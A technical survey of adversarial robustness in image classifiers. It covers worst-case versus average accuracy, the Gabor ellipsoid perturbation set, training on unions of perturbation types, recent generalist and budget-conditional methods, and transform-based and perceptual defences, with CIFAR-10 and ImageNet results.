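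The ranking of architectures does not necessarily hold for Gabor noise, where an ordinary transformer did best in the table above. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* studied networks of at most 90 million parameters on small datasets, and none of its adversarial tests builds perturbations from patterns.

Average accuracy across attacks can also overstate robustness, because a real attacker can choose whichever attack works. The ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 averages 13.9% accuracy in the later version of ImageNet-UA but only 0.3% against its worst attack, which overlays coloured polygons. Accuracy can fall further if the attacker may choose a different attack for each image. Suppose a model has 50% accuracy under each of nine attacks. Against such an attacker, its accuracy is still 50% if the same images fail every time, but only $0.5^9$, or 0.2%, if the failures are independent.

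Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, tested with several norms. The exact figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from a single-author preprint written mainly to present a testing tool. MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that Talluri also reviews, found a gap in the same direction. It tested 16 defended models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each, and in the worst case their accuracy was below random guessing. That result partly reflects how strong the strongest attacks were.

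### Two readings of the evidence

One reading of these results is that adversarial training merely fits the attack used in training. OpenAI's *Testing robustness*, a summary of the first ImageNet-UA results, comes close to this reading when it states that robustness to a known distortion "can reduce robustness against unforeseen distortions." A weaker reading is that adversarial training meets its objective, which covers only a small set of perturbations.

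Adversarial training can protect a network against more than the attack used to train it. Networks trained with PGD keep much of their accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes a method that uses no gradients. They have learned to withstand much of the set of allowed perturbations, including some that PGD would not have found during training. This did not happen with the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with the single-step FGSM attack, which fitted only that attack and failed against a different one on the same set.

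The evidence is also against a restated version of the strong reading, that adversarial training fits the set of perturbations it trains on and gives no robustness outside it. ℓ2 training more than tripled the average score against unforeseen attacks, and pixel-trained networks kept 27.3% accuracy under DCT attacks that change many pixels by more than the training budget allowed. The ResNet-50 results for strong Gabor noise are the best support for this version, but they cover only one attack at one size.

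The strong reading holds only as a claim about trade-offs: past some point, more training against one set reduces robustness to others. The decline from 42.3 to 31.8 and the loss of robustness to fog both support this. But the reduction is limited, since even the model with an average of 31.8 did more than twice as well as an undefended model.

The weak reading fits better. Perturbations outside the set do not appear in the training objective, so training affects robustness to them only as a by-product. It can help, as with JPEG perturbations, or hurt, as with fog, and nobody can reliably predict which. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience against adversarial examples, notes that there is little theory about which unforeseen attacks a given defence will withstand.

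One theoretical argument relies on smoothness. If a model's scores can change by at most $K$ times the Euclidean length of a perturbation, then every short perturbation is harmless, whatever its pattern. This may be part of why ℓ2 training carries over better than ℓ∞ training. But the bound weakens in proportion to length, so it offers little against strong Gabor noise, whose perturbations are long. Regularisation can make $K$ smaller, but according to *Position*, stronger regularisation lowers clean accuracy even as it improves robustness to unforeseen attacks.

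On the weak reading, a RobustBench score remains accurate for its stated ball and budget, and the success of the Gabor-frame attack does not contradict it. How strongly that success shows that ℓ∞ training is narrow depends on the accuracy a model could reach if it trained on the Gabor set itself, which nobody has measured. The defended ImageNet models kept 36.6% accuracy against transferred Gabor perturbations. If specialised training could reach only 40%, these models would already have 92% of the attainable accuracy, and the perturbations would be too strong for any model. If it could reach 75%, they would have only 49% of the attainable accuracy, and the gap would be a failure of ℓ∞ training to extend to this set.

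## Training against several kinds of perturbation

If ℓ∞ training leaves a model open to Gabor perturbations, an obvious remedy is to train on those perturbations too. Kouni and colleagues propose this and leave it for future work. They would replace the usual ball in the training objective with the Gabor ellipsoid:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta^TM\delta \,\le\, \varepsilon^2} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

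Training with the ellipsoid should take about as much computation as ordinary adversarial training, because each projection onto it is fast compared with a pass through the network. With seven attack steps, as in the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues, each batch needs eight gradient computations instead of the one in training without an attack.

Choosing the budget is harder. By the earlier calculation, the published CIFAR-100 budget allows changes larger than turning a whole colour channel from black to white, and no network could learn to withstand those. If small steps kept the perturbations well inside the ellipsoid, training would still work, but the region it covered would depend on the step size and the number of steps instead of on $\varepsilon$. Training would have to start from much smaller budgets and double them, as was done for the attacks in ImageNet-UA.

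The network might also learn to resist these perturbations by filtering out a narrow band of frequencies, without becoming more robust to anything else. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the worst perturbation in the ellipsoid lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sqrt{w^TM^{-1}w}$, so training mainly penalises weight on the waves that the ellipsoid allows to be largest. With the published settings, these waves fall in a narrow band and repeat about every four pixels. The ellipsoid also barely allows any change in overall brightness, so training on it alone would do little to protect against brightness changes.

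Success would therefore require more than high accuracy against the training attack. The network should also withstand stronger attacks within the same ellipsoid, including one that uses no gradients, and keep most of its ℓ∞ accuracy. It should outperform a simple baseline, an ℓ∞-trained network behind a fixed filter that removes the four-pixel band. Protection that carried over to Gabor frames with other windows and frequency steps would be even stronger evidence.

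### Three ways to train on a union

Because the ellipsoid leaves out most pixel perturbations, a defender would want to train on both sets. The objective for $k$ sets is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two ways to approximate this. Both run one attack per perturbation set on every image. The average method trains on all the resulting perturbations, and the worst-case method trains only on the one with the highest loss. If an ℓ∞ attack raises an image's loss to 0.5 and a Gabor attack raises it to 2.5, the average method trains on both perturbations, while the worst-case method trains only on the Gabor one. The computation required by either method grows in proportion to the number of sets.

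The worst-case method solves the inner problem exactly if every attack finds the maximum in its own set. In practice PGD often misses that maximum, and each attack searches only its own set. Maini, Wong and Kolter address this in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* with a combined-step method called multi steepest descent. At every step it computes one gradient, tries the steepest step and projection for each set, and keeps the candidate with the highest loss. The perturbation can therefore move from one set to another during the search. Including the Gabor ellipsoid would add one candidate per step.

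The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of their CIFAR-10 networks. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if no attack in any of the three sets succeeds.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 0.03 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ1 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| Worst-case | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
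| Average | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Combined-step | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

The combined-step network lost less than three points of ℓ∞ accuracy compared with the network trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, and it did slightly better on ℓ2 perturbations than the network trained only on those. The evaluation was fairly thorough, with ten restarts and several gradient-free attacks. The two simpler methods were less dependable. Both were sensitive to their settings, and their order reversed on MNIST, where worst-case training reached 42.1% and average training 34.9%.

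The three attacks also break many of the same images. If they broke images independently, the combined-step network would keep only about 16% accuracy against all of them, but it keeps 47.0%. Tramèr and Boneh saw the same pattern and suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation. This overlap is encouraging for union training because each added perturbation set need not break many new images.

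Adversarial training on a union of perturbation types can itself cause gradient masking, as it did on MNIST. Networks trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3 learned to ignore pixel values below roughly that level in their first layer. An ℓ∞ attack of that size can't push a black pixel past the threshold, while an ℓ2 or ℓ1 attack can, but the gradient is zero until the pixel crosses, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three norms learned the same thresholding and seemed robust to PGD in each norm, but gradient-free attacks cut their accuracy to about half.

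### A case where no classifier can resist both sets

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that robustness to one set can rule out robustness to another. Their example has two equally likely classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one strong feature $x_0$, which equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, which are independent normal variables with variance 1 and a small mean $y\mu$, where $\mu = c/\sqrt d$ for some constant $c$.

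If $d = 10{,}000$ and $c = 2$, then $\mu = 0.02$. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, but an ℓ1 perturbation of size 2 can reverse that feature. A classifier can instead add up the weak features. Their sum averages 200 in the first class, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. An ℓ1 perturbation of size 2 changes this sum by at most 2, but an ℓ∞ perturbation of only 0.04 can make all the weak features look like those of the other class.

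The theorem says that no classifier escapes this dilemma. For an ℓ∞ budget of $2\mu$ and an ℓ1 budget of 2, the average of the two error rates is at least 1/2, which is no better than always giving the same answer. A short argument shows why:

1. Start with the class $+1$ and let the ℓ∞ attacker reverse the weak features. The strong feature still points to $+1$, and the weak ones now point to $-1$.
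2. Start with the class $-1$ and let the ℓ1 attacker reverse the strong feature. The result has exactly the same distribution.
3. A classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so whenever it is right in one it is wrong in the other. The same holds with the classes exchanged.

A second theorem gives nearly the same bound for ℓ∞ perturbations combined with small rotations and shifts of the image.

The argument extends to other pairs of sets, including an ℓ∞ ball and a Gabor ellipsoid, if the evidence for the class splits into two independent parts and each set can completely reverse one of them. Photographs probably contain evidence that neither set can reverse at modest budgets. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distribution is much simpler than real data and does not show that adversarial examples are unavoidable.

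In their CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations were somewhat less robust than networks trained against only one. The single-perturbation networks reached 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 and 66.2% against ℓ1 perturbations of about 7.84, so a network with no trade-off could reach up to 66.2% against both. Worst-case training reached 61.1%. The jointly trained networks fitted their training images perfectly, so this shortfall appeared only on new images, and more training data might reduce it.

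### Multiplicative weights over six attacks

Awasthi and colleagues use a different objective. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the average loss under attack $i$. They look for

$$\min_\theta\; \max_i\; L_i(\theta),$$

which takes the worst attack for the whole dataset instead of for each image. It therefore does not directly defend against an attacker who chooses the attack image by image.

Their algorithm treats training as a game between the network and an opponent who chooses the attack:

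1. Give every attack the weight $w_i = 1$.
2. Train the network on the weighted sum of the losses.
3. Multiply each $w_i$ by $e^{\eta L_i(\theta)}$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, and return to step 2.
4. After $T$ rounds, average the outputs of the $T$ networks.

Attacks that still do damage gain weight. For example, if $\eta = 1$ and two equally weighted attacks have losses of 1 and 2, their shares would become 27% and 73% after one round.

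Suppose the losses never exceed $R$ and each round's training comes within $b$ of the best possible weighted loss. With a suitable $\eta$ and a number of rounds proportional to $R^2\log k/a^2$, the averaged network's worst loss is within $a + b$ of the optimum. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of sets, so going from six sets to seven raises it by only about 9%. However, nobody can guarantee a small $b$ for a neural network, so the theorem is more a reason to try the method than a guarantee of its result.

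The practical version needs less computation and storage. For each batch, it picks one attack at random with probability proportional to the attack's weight, and it updates the weights every few epochs using a separate validation set. It averages the parameters of the last three networks instead of storing many networks. Training on six attacks took 9.5 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.7 hours for the pixel ℓ∞ attack alone.

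Each of the six attacks limits the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm of the change to either the pixels or the DCT coefficients. The table compares the method's accuracy, in percent, with that of alternating between attacks during training.

| Attack | Taking turns | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel ℓ∞ | 30.0 | 39.1 |
| Pixel ℓ2 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| Pixel ℓ1 | 53.5 | 46.9 |
| DCT ℓ∞ | 45.6 | 42.3 |
| DCT ℓ2 | 72.0 | 71.2 |
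| DCT ℓ1 | 41.4 | 43.0 |
| Best of six for each image | 29.7 | 36.2 |
| None (clean images) | 81.8 | 80.7 |

(A second table in the paper assigns the right-hand figures to an ensemble of the three networks, and gives 37.8% against the best of six for averaged parameters. The conclusion is the same either way.)

The jointly trained network keeps about 40% accuracy under both the pixel and DCT ℓ∞ attacks, so joint training largely removes the weakness that each specialist had in the other basis. Its accuracy is about five points below the pixel specialist's under the pixel attack and about ten points below the DCT specialist's under the DCT attack.

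Although there were six attacks, the network effectively trained on four sets of perturbations. The two ℓ2 balls are the same set, because an orthogonal transform preserves length. With a budget of 0.1, that ball also fits inside both ℓ1 balls, because a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.1 has an ℓ1 norm of at most $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$, and the ℓ1 budget is 7.84.

The tests used PGD and a similar ℓ1 attack, mostly without restarts, and included no gradient-free attack. Tramèr and Boneh found gradient masking on MNIST, so it could account for some of the robustness here too. Running AutoAttack, along with a version that searches the DCT sets, would help settle this.

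### Recent methods

Newer work tries to avoid training one network on conflicting tasks at the same time. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains several copies of a network, each on its own task, such as resisting ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations. A global network keeps a running average of their parameters, and late in training the copies periodically restart from that average. The final model is the size of one network.

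On CIFAR-10, with WideResNet-32-10 and AutoAttack, the results in percent were:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 87.3 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Average | 87.6 | 45.6 | 63.0 |
| Combined-step | 86.3 | 46.7 | 67.1 |
| Generalist (ℓ∞ and ℓ2) | 88.1 | 53.3 | 68.1 |

Wang and colleagues report a "union" score of 60.7% for the last model, but they define it as the mean of the two robust accuracies. If an attacker can choose either set, accuracy can't exceed 53.3%.

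Surprisingly, a network trained on two sets beats the ℓ∞ specialist by seven points on ℓ∞ perturbations. Splitting the tasks may explain only part of this gain, because averaging parameters over training improves robustness by itself, as Wang and colleagues note. A fair comparison would give the specialist the same averaging. On ImageNet, the gains over standard adversarial training were only one or two points. The ℓ2 budget there was about 0.25, roughly a twenty-fourth of the distance to a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, so the second set added little to the first.

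The tests on unseen perturbations use common corruptions such as blur, not attacks. Some of the comparison figures also look doubtful. The combined-step method scores 48.0% on one corruption benchmark with a ResNet-18 and 85.8% with the larger network, a gap that network size is unlikely to explain.

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, vary the budget instead of the shape of the perturbation set. Their network takes the ℓ∞ budget as an extra input, and a small module, which adds 4.6% more parameters, uses it to rescale and shift the network's internal features. During training the budget varies from batch to batch or image to image, with extra emphasis on clean images.

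On CIFAR-10, the conditional WideResNet-28-10 scored 94.6% on clean images and 46.6% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, while a network trained only at 8/255 scored 86.4% and 45.1%. But on Tiny-ImageNet, the conditional WideResNet-28-10 scored only 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the network trained only at 8/255.

The main difficulty is that a defender rarely knows the attacker's budget. ℓ∞ balls are nested, so an attacker with the largest budget can use every perturbation in the smaller balls. The network achieves the high clean accuracy only when it is set for clean images. Hou and Liu report that the method tolerates a wrong setting fairly well, but it still doesn't address Gabor perturbations, which no ℓ∞ budget describes.

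### Building a transform or a perceptual distance into the defence

A defender can also change the model. In *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022) added a pooling layer based on the Haar wavelet transform to a wide residual network and trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested it with AutoAttack and attacks adapted to the defence, and report considerable robustness.

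Their theoretical case is weaker. They assume that adversarial vulnerability is a high-frequency phenomenon, which the evidence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet only partly supports. Several of the theorems they adapt bound the wavelet coefficients of a smooth function, but not how much a whole network's scores can change when the image changes.

Other designs put the transform at the front of the network, as *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) does with Gabor filters. A complete Gabor frame can't remove a perturbation by itself, because $\Psi^+\Psi$ is the identity and later layers can recover the attacked image exactly. Any protection has to come from restricting the filters or discarding some of their output. If the layer is differentiable, an attacker can run ordinary white-box PGD through it.

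Sparse front ends discard some of the transform's output, typically by setting small coefficients to zero. In an overcomplete transform, this may remove a faint perturbation spread over many coefficients while keeping the strong patterns in the image. But coefficients near the threshold become more sensitive to small changes. With a threshold of 0.10, raising a coefficient from 0.09 to 0.11 changes the output from 0 to 0.11, more than five times the change in the input. The gradient is also zero below the threshold, as in the MNIST networks, so a plain PGD test could badly overstate robustness.

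An adapted attack would replace the threshold with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or use no gradients. Such tests matter because adapted attacks on MeanSparse found failures that the standard attacks had missed.

Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed in 2020, changes the perturbation set instead. It measures the size of a change by how far it moves the internal features $\phi$ of a neural network:

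$$\{\delta : \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon\}.$$

For small perturbations, this set is close to an ellipsoid. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\phi$ at $x$, the condition becomes roughly $\delta^TJ^TJ\delta \le \varepsilon^2$, the same form as the Gabor limit with $M = J^TJ$. But this $M$ changes with the image, so the set can allow more change in a textured area than in clear sky, which the Gabor ellipsoid with the published settings can't do.

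Laidlaw and colleagues built attacks for this set and used them in both training and testing, so the defence faced adapted attacks. The defence's main weakness is that $\phi$ is a neural network, which an attacker may be able to fool. A change that people notice easily could leave $\phi$ almost unchanged, and some changes that people can't see could change it a lot. One could check whether Gabor perturbations fall inside the perceptual set by measuring their distance under $\phi$.

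### Can a list of sets be long enough?

Any finite list of perturbations used in training leaves some out, and an attacker can use those. Even mixtures of the listed kinds can lower accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who divides the budget between two kinds of perturbation, for example half the allowed rotation and half the allowed ℓ∞ change. For networks trained on both kinds, this lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

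Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a linear classifier, a mixture would be no stronger than the stronger of its two parts. If one perturbation lowers the score by 2 and the other by 3, a mixture lowers it by an amount between 2 and 3. A mixture of ℓ∞ and Gabor perturbations should behave similarly while both are small. At large Gabor budgets, a network is no longer close to linear, and the mixture could be stronger than either part.

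Training on another type of perturbation may also do little to protect a network against the types left out. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best ℓ2-trained model of Kang and colleagues averaged 50.7 against the six unforeseen attacks. Joint training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations raised the average only to 50.9. One likely reason is that training on small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations does not prepare a network for large, structured changes such as fog.

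The best reply to this objection is that a defender doesn't have to list the sets one by one, because training on a broad set covers every smaller set inside it, as the ℓ1 balls covered the ℓ2 ball in Awasthi and colleagues' experiment. The gains from ℓ2 training on ImageNet-UA also show that training on an imperfect set can protect against many perturbations outside it.

A perturbation set can also be too broad. An ℓ2 ball large enough to contain the published Gabor ellipsoid for CIFAR-100 would also contain changes that erase the picture. The ideal set would contain every change that leaves the object recognisable to people. The trade-off theorem does not rule out robustness on this set, since people classify those images correctly. But nobody can define this set precisely, and perceptual distances only approximate it.

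Testing on perturbation sets left out of training would show how much it helps to train on varied sets. For example, one could train a network on pixel ℓ∞, DCT ℓ∞ and a Gabor ellipsoid of modest size, then attack it with perturbations built from a few curvelets. One could then compare its robustness with that of networks trained only on ℓ2 perturbations and networks trained on the curvelet set itself. If the first network came much closer to the curvelet-trained networks than the ℓ2-trained ones did, using a few varied sets would be worth the extra training.
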